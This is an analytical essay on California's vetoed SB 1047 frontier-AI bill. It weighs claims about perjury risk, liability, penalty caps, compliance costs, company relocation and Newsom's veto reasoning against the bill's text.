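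Other developers filled the gap, and the strongest of them were Chinese. In January 2025, less than four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, which was better at reasoning than any open American model. Ion Stoica had predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. They did so even though the bill failed, so his prediction can no longer serve as evidence against it. The law might still have done harm by putting American models further behind.

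Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Startups therefore have free models that are close to the best paid ones, and no longer depend on Meta for them.

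The small gap also makes the bill's restriction on release more important than it was in 2024. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with a product that July. If open-weight models are three to seven months behind, the best of them have probably passed both systems in general ability. Some may lack the specific dangerous skills, but a developer would have to test to find out.

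Reflection, the open-weight startup that reportedly plans a larger model for early 2027, could have been among the first to face the restriction. If that model passed both thresholds, Reflection would have had to show that versions stripped of their safeguards posed no unreasonable risk, or keep the weights to itself. This would have directly and seriously harmed a company whose business is publishing weights. Its best defence might have been that competitors' models already provided the same information. If the strongest Chinese open models used too little computing for the bill to cover, information that people could readily get from them would have counted as publicly accessible, and Reflection could have published a model that provided it too.

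## Could a founder have been jailed, and what new liability did the bill create?

Y Combinator raised the possibility of prison in its June 2024 letter to Wiener and two other legislators. It argued that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who abuse a model, not with its developers, and wrote that a penalty of perjury meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* reprints the passage.

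At the time, the bill made lying to the state punishable as perjury and set civil penalties for developers that did too little to prevent catastrophic misuse. Y Combinator wrongly claimed that doing too little to prevent such misuse carried the criminal penalty.

### The yearly certificate

The perjury wording belonged to a compliance certificate, which was already in the California Legislature's spring draft. Under the California Legislature's text of 3 July, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign one every year while the model remained in use, and the first was due within 30 days of release. Besides declaring that the company was complying, the officer had to cover three subjects:

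- the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, and the results of the company's assessment;
- the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them;
- how the officer had checked all this, including which materials he or she had reviewed.

Only the developer of a covered model had to file a certificate, so the founder of the X-ray company would never have signed one. At a young company that did train a covered model, the signing officer could easily have been a founder.

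### What perjury requires

A person commits perjury in California by willfully declaring, under oath or penalty of perjury, that something material is true while knowing it is false. The sentence can be up to four years, as the Chamber of Progress noted. If an officer certified that the company's tests found no serious help with biological weapons, and a few months later someone used the model to make one, the officer would have committed perjury only if they knew the certification was false when they made it.

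An officer who believed the results would not have committed perjury, however badly the company had designed its tests, though the company might still have owed a civil penalty. An officer who signed the certificate after staff said the model had failed would have been lying and could have gone to prison. The crime would have been complete on signing, even if nobody ever misused the model.

An officer who signed without reading the results would have faced greater legal risk, because California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false. This is the closest case to Y Combinator's claim that a developer could be jailed, but the offence would have been vouching for unread results, not failing to foresee someone else's crime. An officer could have avoided it by reading the results and stating any doubts.

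### Wiener's reply and Andreessen Horowitz's answer

Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and "irresponsible" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He correctly wrote that lying on the certificate would be a crime, as it is on a driver's licence application or a tax return, and that good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model's performance and harms resulting from the model are not perjury.

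He also called Andreessen Horowitz misleading for writing that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" on model developers. The firm's statement was literally true of the bill's text at the time, but it left out that criminal liability applied only to people who lied.

Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument on 2 August. The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected that officers would have to certify the size of harms that had never happened and the chance that untested safeguards would fail. It warned that an officer could be prosecuted for omitting a dire possibility "regardless of likelihood".

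The last part was wrong. The certificate covered harms that a model might "reasonably" cause, so an officer had no duty to list far-fetched ones, and an honest forecast that proved wrong would not be a lie. The firm also wrongly suggested that developers would have to certify risks before a product was commercially available. That had been true of the exemption the Assembly committee removed in June, but the July text gave developers until 30 days after release.

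The firm was more convincing when it predicted that a cautious lawyer would tell the officer to list every conceivable danger on the certificate. The state would learn very little from such a certificate. The firm cited research on financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts. The oath was much more likely to lead to padded certificates than to founders being imprisoned.

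The bill required "appropriate" protections against misuse, but leading researchers disagreed about what was appropriate. In *California’s proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, Andrew Ng asked how a team could then declare under penalty of perjury that it had complied. An honest declaration would not have been perjury even if a court later disagreed with it. But his objection to the duty itself would have applied even without the perjury penalty.

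The Chamber of Progress repeated the prison claim after Wiener's reply. It imagined a criminal using AI to write a phishing email and the state investigating the developer for perjury, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But the bill did not make developers criminally responsible for what users did. A fairer comparison would be prosecuting Ford's chief engineer for signing a safety certificate he knew was false.

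### Fact-checks and the August removal

Brookings examined Y Combinator's jail claim in September 2024 and concluded that perjury would probably not work that way in court. It also noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even fewer convictions, because intent is hard to prove. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* had made the same point in defending the bill, and Lovely's *Lies and deception* called the jail claim "flatly untrue". Brookings is the more useful check because Lovely was attacking the venture capitalists' whole campaign. Brookings also reported the best remaining worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury provision. An investigation can damage a company even if no charge follows.

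The NVCA (2024) worded its warning more carefully that August, listing "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities". This was a fair description of the risk for knowing misrepresentation, as long as the bill kept its perjury wording.

The amendments of 15 August replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement of compliance, and Calvin wrote that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability". An officer who deliberately filed a false statement would have faced only whatever penalties existing law provides for false documents. The drafters also made a small change that responded more directly to Andreessen Horowitz. The July certificate had to set out "the nature and magnitude" of possible critical harms, while the statement in the California Legislature's enrolled text had to give "an assessment" of them. An officer would therefore have been reporting a judgement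 rather than attesting to a fact about the future.

Brookings thought removing the perjury provision might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are rare. By the time the bill reached Newsom, though, anyone still warning of prison was describing a provision it no longer contained.

### What developers could already be sued for

Y Combinator had also called the bill's approach "a standard of product liability no other product in the world suffers from". Makers of ordinary products face a harsher civil standard in one respect, because under strict products liability they can be liable for a defective product even if they took all reasonable care. Whether that rule applies to software is unsettled, so AI developers have mostly had to think about negligence.

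To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and caused the injury by doing so. Wiener pointed out that negligence law already applied to every developer, large or small, and that any injured person could sue. He described the bill's liability as "profoundly smaller and more narrow".

Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was limited in practice, because a contract usually governs the use of software and courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. That rule limits claims by a customer whose chatbot loses it money, but it would not stop a claim by the family of someone killed in an attack, since the family has no contract with the developer. Of the harms in SB 1047, the rule matters most for cyberattacks, where much of the damage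 may be lost business.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains more broadly why developers are hard to sue. Most tort liability concerns physical harm, it is often difficult to prove that software caused any, and lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care for writing software. Wiener described the law correctly, but the firm was closer to right about how often it had affected software companies in practice.

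a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* argues that existing liability rules are flexible and already adapting to AI, and recommends using them against harmful uses. But if existing law adapts well enough to make new rules unnecessary, it must also expose developers to some of the liability that the firm called new in 2024. These positions can be reconciled by applying the old rules only to people who misuse a model, but the victims of a mass killing would recover little by suing the killer.

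### What the bill added

Andreessen Horowitz was correct that SB 1047 would have created new liability for companies above the thresholds. Negligence law makes a company liable only after someone suffers a loss, but the bill would have made it unlawful to train a covered model without a written protocol, or to skip an audit, even if no one suffered a loss.

The Attorney General could have sought punitive damages and legal fees as well as penalties, court orders and damages, which would have given the state's lawyers a reason to investigate. Private citizens could not have sued under the bill, except for employees seeking protection from retaliation. Courts could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to escape responsibility, so training a model inside an empty subsidiary would have been risky for a developer.

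SB 1047 would probably also have made ordinary tort suits against developers easier for victims to win. Neither letter mentioned this effect, and Wiener's comparison treated the bill and existing law as separate. California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, so a victim could have used a developer's violation of SB 1047 to help prove negligence.

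Auditors and operators of large computing clusters could also have faced penalties. Other companies that trained nothing above the thresholds could have been penalized only under the whistleblower rules. A startup doing contract work for a covered developer could have faced a penalty for retaliating against an employee. The enrolled text used the Labor Code's penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. California employers already faced that penalty for punishing people who reported lawbreaking, and the bill extended the protection to people who reported dangerous models that broke no law.

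### Penalties of 10 and 30 percent

The enrolled text capped the civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for each later one. If a developer used $120 million of computing at market prices, the caps were:

| Violation | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% × $120 million | $12 million |
| Each later one | 30% × $120 million | $36 million |
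| One first and three later | $12 million + 3 × $36 million | $120 million |

The enrolled text set no overall limit on penalties for developers, although it capped penalties for related violations by cluster operators and auditors at $10 million. It also didn't explain how to count violations, so a company that skipped an audit and published no audit report might have committed one violation or two. The penalty amounts were maximums, and a judge could have awarded much less.

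The bill's wording also left the penalty cap unclear for companies that became developers by fine-tuning. For a company that spent $42 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $139 million to train, the cap for a first violation would have been $4.2 million if only its own computing counted, and about $18 million if the original training counted too.

In its August letter, NVCA quoted an old penalty formula based on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. In June, the legislature had changed the basis to the cost of computing. The old formula would have produced a larger penalty for a developer that also spent heavily on data.

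The penalties were small compared with the harms the bill covered. If a cyberattack did $500 million of damage, a $12 million penalty would be 2.4 percent of the loss. Having to pay damages would have been a far greater risk for a developer.

### When could the Attorney General sue?

Wiener wrongly wrote in his letter that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had failed to test its model or reduce catastrophic risk, and "if a catastrophe then occurs". The version of the bill in print at the time contained no such limit.

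| Remedy | Text in print on 1 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Any violation from 2026 | Only if the violation caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety |
| Court order | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No stated condition |
| Damages | No stated condition | No stated condition |

Under the July versions, a developer that sold access to a $120 million model and failed to publish its price list could have faced a penalty of up to $12 million, even if nobody was hurt. Wiener's letter, which was meant to correct other people's errors about the text, would have given founders who trusted it a false picture of the bill. He may have been describing what he intended, since he had promised the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June that he would rework the enforcement rules.

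The August amendments brought the bill closer to his description, but a penalty still did not require a catastrophe. A violation that caused any bodily harm or property damage was enough, and so was one that posed an imminent risk, even if no harm followed. A developer whose poor security let thieves copy its model weights might also have faced a penalty, because the violation would have led to a theft, though of the developer's own property.

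Brookings made a similar mistake while correcting others. It wrote that after August the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The new limit applied to penalties, and the harm did not have to be critical. Tech Policy Press more accurately described the change as a cut to the Attorney General's power to seek civil penalties before harm occurred.

### Was the bill too vague?

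Some complaints about vagueness concerned words that hardly mattered. Y Combinator wrote that courts could stretch "frontier model" to cover Google's search algorithm. Wiener carelessly answered that the bill did not use the term. It appeared in the name of the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but it did not determine which models the bill covered. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the definition of artificial intelligence relied on undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments". The definition was broad enough that a simple spreadsheet might arguably have met it, but the bill would not have covered the spreadsheet without $100 million of training.

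The standard of care mattered much more. Opponents often exaggerated it. For example, a coalition letter that R Street published claimed developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. When Andreessen Horowitz made a similar claim, Lovely replied that the bill had "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'". That was also wrong, because the spring versions required a developer seeking an exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, though that phrase did not mean a guarantee either.

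"Reasonable assurance" was hard to define, and the August change to "reasonable care" gave judges a concept with centuries of case law behind it. Andreessen Horowitz had also argued that vague laws may be unconstitutional, especially if they carry criminal penalties. Removing the perjury provision greatly weakened that argument.

Case law could not settle how to test an AI model, however. A developer might ask 30 volunteers to plan a mock biological attack, half of them using its model, and find no clear difference between the groups. If it released the model and an attacker later used it, the Attorney General's expert could testify that 30 people were too few to detect a dangerous effect. The developer's expert could reply that there was no agreed minimum, and the jury would have to choose between them.

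The sponsors answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that leading companies had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing. Those promises show that testing was possible, but they contain no agreed pass mark. Andreessen Horowitz was right that the lack of standard measures would cause problems for auditors as well as developers.

Much would have depended on what other companies did, because courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those published by companies with similarly powerful models. A developer could have read those protocols before writing its own, and matching them would have given it a strong defence. That defence would not have been conclusive, since an entire industry can be careless.

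This would have reduced the uncertainty for Google or OpenAI more than for a newcomer. The bill compared developers by the power of their models and had no lower standard for companies with small staffs. The first startup to cross the threshold would have had its protocol judged against those of companies with entire departments for safety testing.

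## Would compliance costs have driven companies out of California or favoured the largest ones?

Any company above SB 1047's thresholds would have had to pay for a safety protocol, testing, lawyers and a yearly audit. Opponents predicted that some companies would leave California to avoid these costs, and that smaller ones would lose ground to rivals that could easily afford to comply.

### Could a company escape by moving?

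Y Combinator wrote in its June letter that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written" and that this would give developers a huge incentive to leave. That month, Andreessen Horowitz partner Midha (2024) predicted in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that most startups would "simply have to relocate". Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work".

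The California Legislature's enrolled bill defined "developer" and "person" without mentioning California. Y Combinator was wrong that the text exempted companies from other states, and Wiener's claim that it covered only companies doing business in California was also incorrect. The state's main privacy law does cover only businesses that do business in California. New York's later law on frontier models similarly applies to developers who make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

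Courts would have had to decide how far SB 1047 reached outside California. California courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended it to, and they can hear a case only against a company with enough connection to the state. If a Texas company had trained a covered model in Texas and sold access to Californians, the Attorney General would have had a good argument that the bill's pre-release duties applied, because the company was offering the model in California. It would have been harder to argue that the company had needed a safety protocol before it began training in Texas.

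Wiener was therefore probably close to right about how the bill would have worked, even though the legislature hadn't written it into the bill. A company would have gained little by moving its headquarters to Austin unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

### Andreessen Horowitz's two arguments

In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states far more than it benefited California. In the next paragraph, it argued that the bill "will not regulate the conduct of developers outside of California", so developers could avoid it by moving. It reasoned that because the bill's text contained no link to California, courts would presume that it did not apply outside the state.

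The arguments that companies would leave California and that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states can both be true only to a limited extent. If a court had confined the bill to companies in California, they could have avoided it by moving. The constitutional objection would then have been weaker, though it would not have disappeared, because those companies sell to the whole country. If a court had applied the bill to developers everywhere, the objection would have been stronger, but moving would have been pointless. Lawyers can properly argue both points in the alternative, but using both to forecast what would happen to startups counts the same worry twice.

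The constitutional argument was also weaker than the firm implied. The firm cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, to show that most justices still accept the test that weighs a law's burdens against its local benefits. That was true, but the Court ruled against the pork producers and let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. A rule about AI models offered to Californians would have been in a similar legal position. The bill's pre-training duties were more open to challenge because they could have applied to work done entirely outside California.

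### Would companies have left anyway?

Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Tesla and HP had moved their headquarters to Texas and that Apple was building a large campus in North Carolina. But according to the newspaper headline the firm cited, HP moved to save money and recruit talent. A company that moves to Texas stops paying Californian rents and taxes, though it must still follow California's rules on products it sells in California.

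A closer precedent was Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release an advanced model in the European Union because of EU regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, both cited it. Lofgren (2024) warned Wiener on 7 August that companies might "simply not release models in California". Companies could have done this, but it would have been awkward for those with their headquarters and much of their staff in the state. It might not have helped them either, since a developer based in California would have had duties under the bill wherever its customers were.

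The most alarming forecast came from Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), published on 12 August by a foundation linked to the California Chamber of Commerce. It concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or move away, but did not estimate what compliance would cost or consider whether the bill would still cover a company that moved. Its evidence that startups were at risk was Midha's interview. Midha had asked whether the $100 million threshold included data purchases and researchers' salaries, but since 5 June, two weeks before the interview appeared, the bill had counted only computing costs.

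Encina Advisors also listed $1.86 billion of income tax that the state could lose, which was its estimate of the tax paid by everyone working in an industry category that covers most research in the physical, engineering and life sciences. The category had 3,496 establishments, but only a handful could have trained a covered model. The study also gave the growth in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, but the increase is about 132%.

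Some of the study's figures give reason to doubt its conclusion. Startups in the San Francisco Bay Area received 52.6% of the world's venture funding for AI startups in 2023. Founders go there for the investors and engineers, and they would lose some access to both by leaving. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice quotes AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley and who expected the region to keep its advantage under regulation with "a small burden of compliance".

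Wiener also argued that opponents of California's privacy law had wrongly predicted an exodus of companies. The comparison is reasonable because that law also applies to companies that leave the state, but it is not conclusive because the privacy law imposes different costs on far more companies. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, reports that OpenAI repeated the relocation warning in late August and that Wiener called it a "tired argument".

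### Who would have paid?

Midha called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation" and "blatant regulatory capture". A regressive tax takes a larger share from people with less money, and regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Heritage Foundation's *California’s Gift to Big Tech* (2024) made the same case from the conservative side, warning of "insurmountable barriers to entry". The argument has four premises:

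- Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a company pays roughly the same for a protocol or an audit whatever its size.
- A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget.
- Small companies would have had to pay it.
- The cost would have been large enough to stop them competing.

The first two premises are generally true. Andreessen Horowitz noted that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups have to hire expensive outside counsel. One expense under the bill, the maximum penalty, grew with the size of the model because it was a percentage of the training cost. But a company that obeyed the law would never have paid a penalty, and the costs of obeying it were mostly fixed.

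The third premise is false for almost every startup. NVCA, which opposed the bill, counted over 850 Californian AI startups in its letter of 6 August and said they had raised $31 billion in 2024. That is about $36 million each, and a few very large deals probably raise the average. A company with $36 million cannot spend $100 million on computing for one model. NVCA was right that regulation is a heavy burden on small teams, but the bill would not have required these teams to write a safety protocol or pay an auditor.

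The letter also objected to a requirement that legislators had deleted two months earlier, under which developers had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. By the time NVCA (2024) wrote to Newsom on 12 September to ask for a veto, the August amendments had also removed the risk of prison and the proposed new regulator.

The Heritage Foundation acknowledged the bill's $100 million threshold but still complained about reporting requirements for developers "with meager resources". A developer with so little money could not have reached the threshold, though until August the complaint had some basis for companies that fine-tuned covered models.

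Other opponents made a point that weakens the concentration argument. The coalition letter published by R Street complained that a company above the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a model six months later, when computing was cheaper, and face no regulation. The letter exaggerated how fast prices fall, but the cost threshold would have put the duties on companies at the frontier and spared those that followed at lower cost.

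### What would compliance have cost?

People on both sides made claims about the cost of compliance without giving a figure. Gandhi wrote that the "relatively low estimated cost" made leaving the state irrational, but did not give the estimate. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a June analysis that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". They proposed making audits mandatory in the same analysis.

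Estimates for other laws give only a rough guide to SB 1047's compliance costs. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions that would impose different duties from SB 1047. The estimate was $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year.

Official estimates can be uncertain too. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes an official assessment of California's rules on personal data. The assessment put first-year compliance costs at between $89 million and $354 million, depending on how many businesses the rules affected. It valued the work at $56.40 an hour, the average wage of an office worker, a compliance officer and a lawyer. People who can test whether an AI model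 helps with biological weapons are paid much more.

The only estimate for a closely similar law is also the weakest. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document generated with an AI chatbot, estimates that complying with New York's frontier-model law would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours in each later year. This is little better than a guess, but the hours can be converted into dollars. The average wage in the research industry that Encina Advisors examined was $215,968, or about $104 an hour. The table uses the top of the range, at that wage and at $1,000 an hour, to allow for expensive lawyers and overheads. The last row is an arbitrary high figure that leaves room for extensive testing and extra security.

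| Yearly cost | Assumption | Share of a $100 million training run | Equivalent in average salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 million | 2,800 hours at $104 | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| $2.8 million | 2,800 hours at $1,000 | 2.8% | 13 |
| $10 million | Arbitrary high figure | 10% | 46 |

A company would be very unlikely to leave the Bay Area to save 13 salaries. It might consider leaving more seriously to save 46, especially since it would pay them every year the model stayed in use.

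Cybersecurity would probably have cost developers more than paperwork. The enrolled text required protections appropriate to the risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning adversaries with great skill and resources, such as foreign intelligence services. Protecting model weights against such attackers could cost far more than an audit. But a company that had just spent $100 million on a model would want to protect it anyway, so only part of that expense would have been due to the bill. Developers would also have lost revenue if testing delayed a model's release.

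Newspaper readers may have underestimated the cost of breaking the rules. Brice reported penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, but those were the limits for auditors and cluster operators, while a developer could have owed millions.

### New companies just above the threshold

The argument that compliance costs would have favoured the largest companies is strongest for a young company that trains one model for, say, $120 million and competes with companies that spend billions. At $2.8 million a year, compliance would have cost it about 2% of the price of that training run every year. A rival with a $5 billion computing budget might have spent ten times as much on compliance and still used under 1% of its budget.

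One of Wiener's main defences of the bill was that the large laboratories had already promised the White House to carry out safety tests. If so, the bill would have added little to their costs, since they already had the staff and procedures. But a newcomer that had made no such promise would have had to hire staff and develop procedures from scratch, and courts would have compared its protocol with those of the leading laboratories.

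Several things would have reduced the effect. A newcomer could have copied much of the compliance work from the leaders' published protocols. Andreessen Horowitz worried in August that competitors could obtain companies' secrets through public records requests, but the enrolled text allowed redactions for trade secrets and exempted the documents held by the Attorney General from the public records law. The August amendments also ended the threat of fees to support the Frontier Model Division. Only a few covered developers would have shared the cost of that agency, so the fees could have been a heavy fixed cost for the smallest of them.

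A company close to the threshold could also have stayed below it. Cutting a $105 million run to $99 million would have reduced its computing by about 6%, which would hardly have affected the finished model. Staying under $100 million would not have worked for a company trying to match the leaders, such as Reflection, the open-weight startup that agreed to pay $150 million a month for chips. But for Reflection, even the table's $10 million a year would equal only two days of those payments.

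The burden would therefore have fallen hardest on a few companies that could afford one very large training run but little else. Legislators could have helped them by exempting companies with low revenue from the most expensive duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in 2025 that Wiener's next bill had dropped its audit requirement and raised its revenue threshold for large developers to $500 million.

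### Were the tests ready?

Lofgren's main objection was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She argued that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were underdeveloped, so the bill would make companies liable for falling short of guidance that did not yet exist. A company that could not buy a standardised test would have to design its own and defend it, which would add to its compliance costs.

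Lofgren wrongly claimed that the bill required companies to "adhere to" guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Since June, the bill had only required developers to "consider" such guidance. Gandhi correctly pointed this out, but he also wrote that NIST had released guidance in July 2024. Wiener (2024) was more careful in his reply to Lofgren on 11 August. He acknowledged that NIST had not issued final guidance and cited a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, along with testing commitments that companies had made in Seoul.

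Wiener also argued that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never legislating. That is a reply to a demand for certainty, but Lofgren had asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. She was right that the tests had no agreed pass mark, and the state agency's guidance would not have been due until a year after the audits began.

This uncertainty would have burdened newcomers more than the leaders, which had been designing their own tests for some time. But the bill's standard was flexible partly because the tests were immature. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2024 would have become outdated, and a small developer might have had to keep running them after better ones appeared.

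Lofgren still opposed the bill, and on 15 August she and seven other Californian Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes her view that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

### What the large companies' opposition proves

Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to SB 1047, which would be surprising if it had been designed to protect the largest companies. Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. Meta told them it would deter innovation, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate AI instead of the states. None of the bill's three sponsors was a technology company.

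The companies that supported the bill don't fit well with the theory that it favoured the largest ones either. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes Elon Musk's endorsement. His company xAI would have been covered by the bill, and was then a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Brice reports that various AI startups also backed the bill, as did Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion.

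Midha was partly right that well-funded companies would help write the rules, since many of the August amendments matched Anthropic's requests. But most of those changes eased the bill's requirements for everyone, and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning mainly protected companies much smaller than Anthropic.

The large companies' opposition is good evidence that they expected the bill to hurt them overall, but it does not show that the bill would have hurt smaller rivals less than large ones. Suppose compliance and legal risk had cost Google $50 million, and the bill had discouraged a competitor whose absence was worth $20 million to Google. Google would have been $30 million worse off and lobbied against the bill, even though the market would have become more concentrated. The companies also had other reasons to object, such as Meta's interest in publishing its models and a general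 reluctance to let each state write its own AI laws.

Large companies have an obvious reason to describe a law that regulates them as a threat to small ones, so it would also be wrong to treat their warnings as evidence of harm to startups. On 23 August, after that month's amendments, CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, published a coalition letter still arguing that the bill's impact went "far beyond 'Big Tech'".

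## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and does his objection hold?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it covered too few models. Opponents had argued that summer that the bill would affect too many companies.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention startups, small developers or open source. He raised four objections:

- The bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so.
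- It ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.
- It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.
- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom came closest to making the startups' case in a few general remarks about innovation. In one, he warned about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", a phrase awkwardly attached to the end of his sentence about small models. He probably meant that the bill could slow useful work while missing dangerous models.

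Newsom nonetheless agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", and thought California might well need to act alone if Congress did nothing. He thus rejected one of the main arguments OpenAI and Lofgren had made against the bill, that the subject should be left to the federal government. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release from the same day, said the bill was not a "flexible, comprehensive solution" and named experts to advise the state. Their report informed a narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025.

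### A complaint about the startups' own exemption

The performance clause, which the legislature deleted in June, was the closest SB 1047 came to meeting Newsom's objection, because it could have covered a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one. If he had asked the legislature to restore it, startups would have had a much better reason to oppose the bill, since the exemption for cheaper models was the main thing supporters had offered them.

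The X-ray company from earlier sections would have had no duties under SB 1047. But its product is a small specialised model that runs in hospitals, processes patients' records and influences their treatment. By the three tests in Newsom's message, it would be among the first companies to regulate.

Some people who welcomed the veto seem not to have noticed that Newsom objected to the bill's exemption for small models. Nancy Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big tech, dominate AI. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at OpenAI, replied that the governor's letter had treated that exemption as a fault. Mowshowitz quotes both in his commentary on the veto.

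### Do cheap models catch up?

Newsom's small-model argument justifies a veto only if four things are true:

- Models too cheap for SB 1047 can be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or soon will be.
- The bill would have left those models alone.
- People would have relied on the bill anyway and taken fewer precautions.
- The resulting harm would have outweighed any good the bill did.

There is good evidence that cheap models can become dangerous, because the computing needed for a given level of performance falls every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the size of this saving the "compute efficiency gain". If a new method matches last year's model with a third of the computing, the gain is threefold.

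Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three between roughly threefold and fourfold, including a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, puts it at about sixtyfold. For each score on a general index of model ability, its author found the models that had reached that score with the least computing so far and fitted a trend to them. The sixtyfold figure is an average of those trends, with weights the author chose by judgement.

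The low and high estimates partly measure different things. The best-known low estimate covers only pretraining, while the high one uses finished models and so includes the effects of later training and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. In the LessWrong discussion of the MIRI post, a critic thought sixtyfold was too high for developers catching up with the leaders but threefold was too low. Some individual scores in the MIRI data give gains of 16- to 26-fold.

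Suppose a company spent $139 million in 2024 to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, at $1.39 per 10^18 FLOP. The table shows what it would take to match that model later if the price of computing stayed the same.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, $46 million | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, $15 million |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, $9 million | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, $540,000 |
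| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, $2.3 million | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, $39,000 |

Even at the slowest rate, a follower could match the model for under $100 million after about four months. The $39,000 figure comes from extrapolating a disputed estimate a long way, but the figures in the middle of the table are believable given Magic's fiftyfold saving.

A small company may not get the full benefit of more efficient training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that many of the measured gains may come from developers' growing computing budgets rather than from new ideas. If so, a method that saves a lot of computing in a huge training run may save much less in a small one.

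Newsom was still right that the danger could shift to smaller models. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a regulator that relies on computing thresholds would have to keep lowering them, and the approach would probably fail altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

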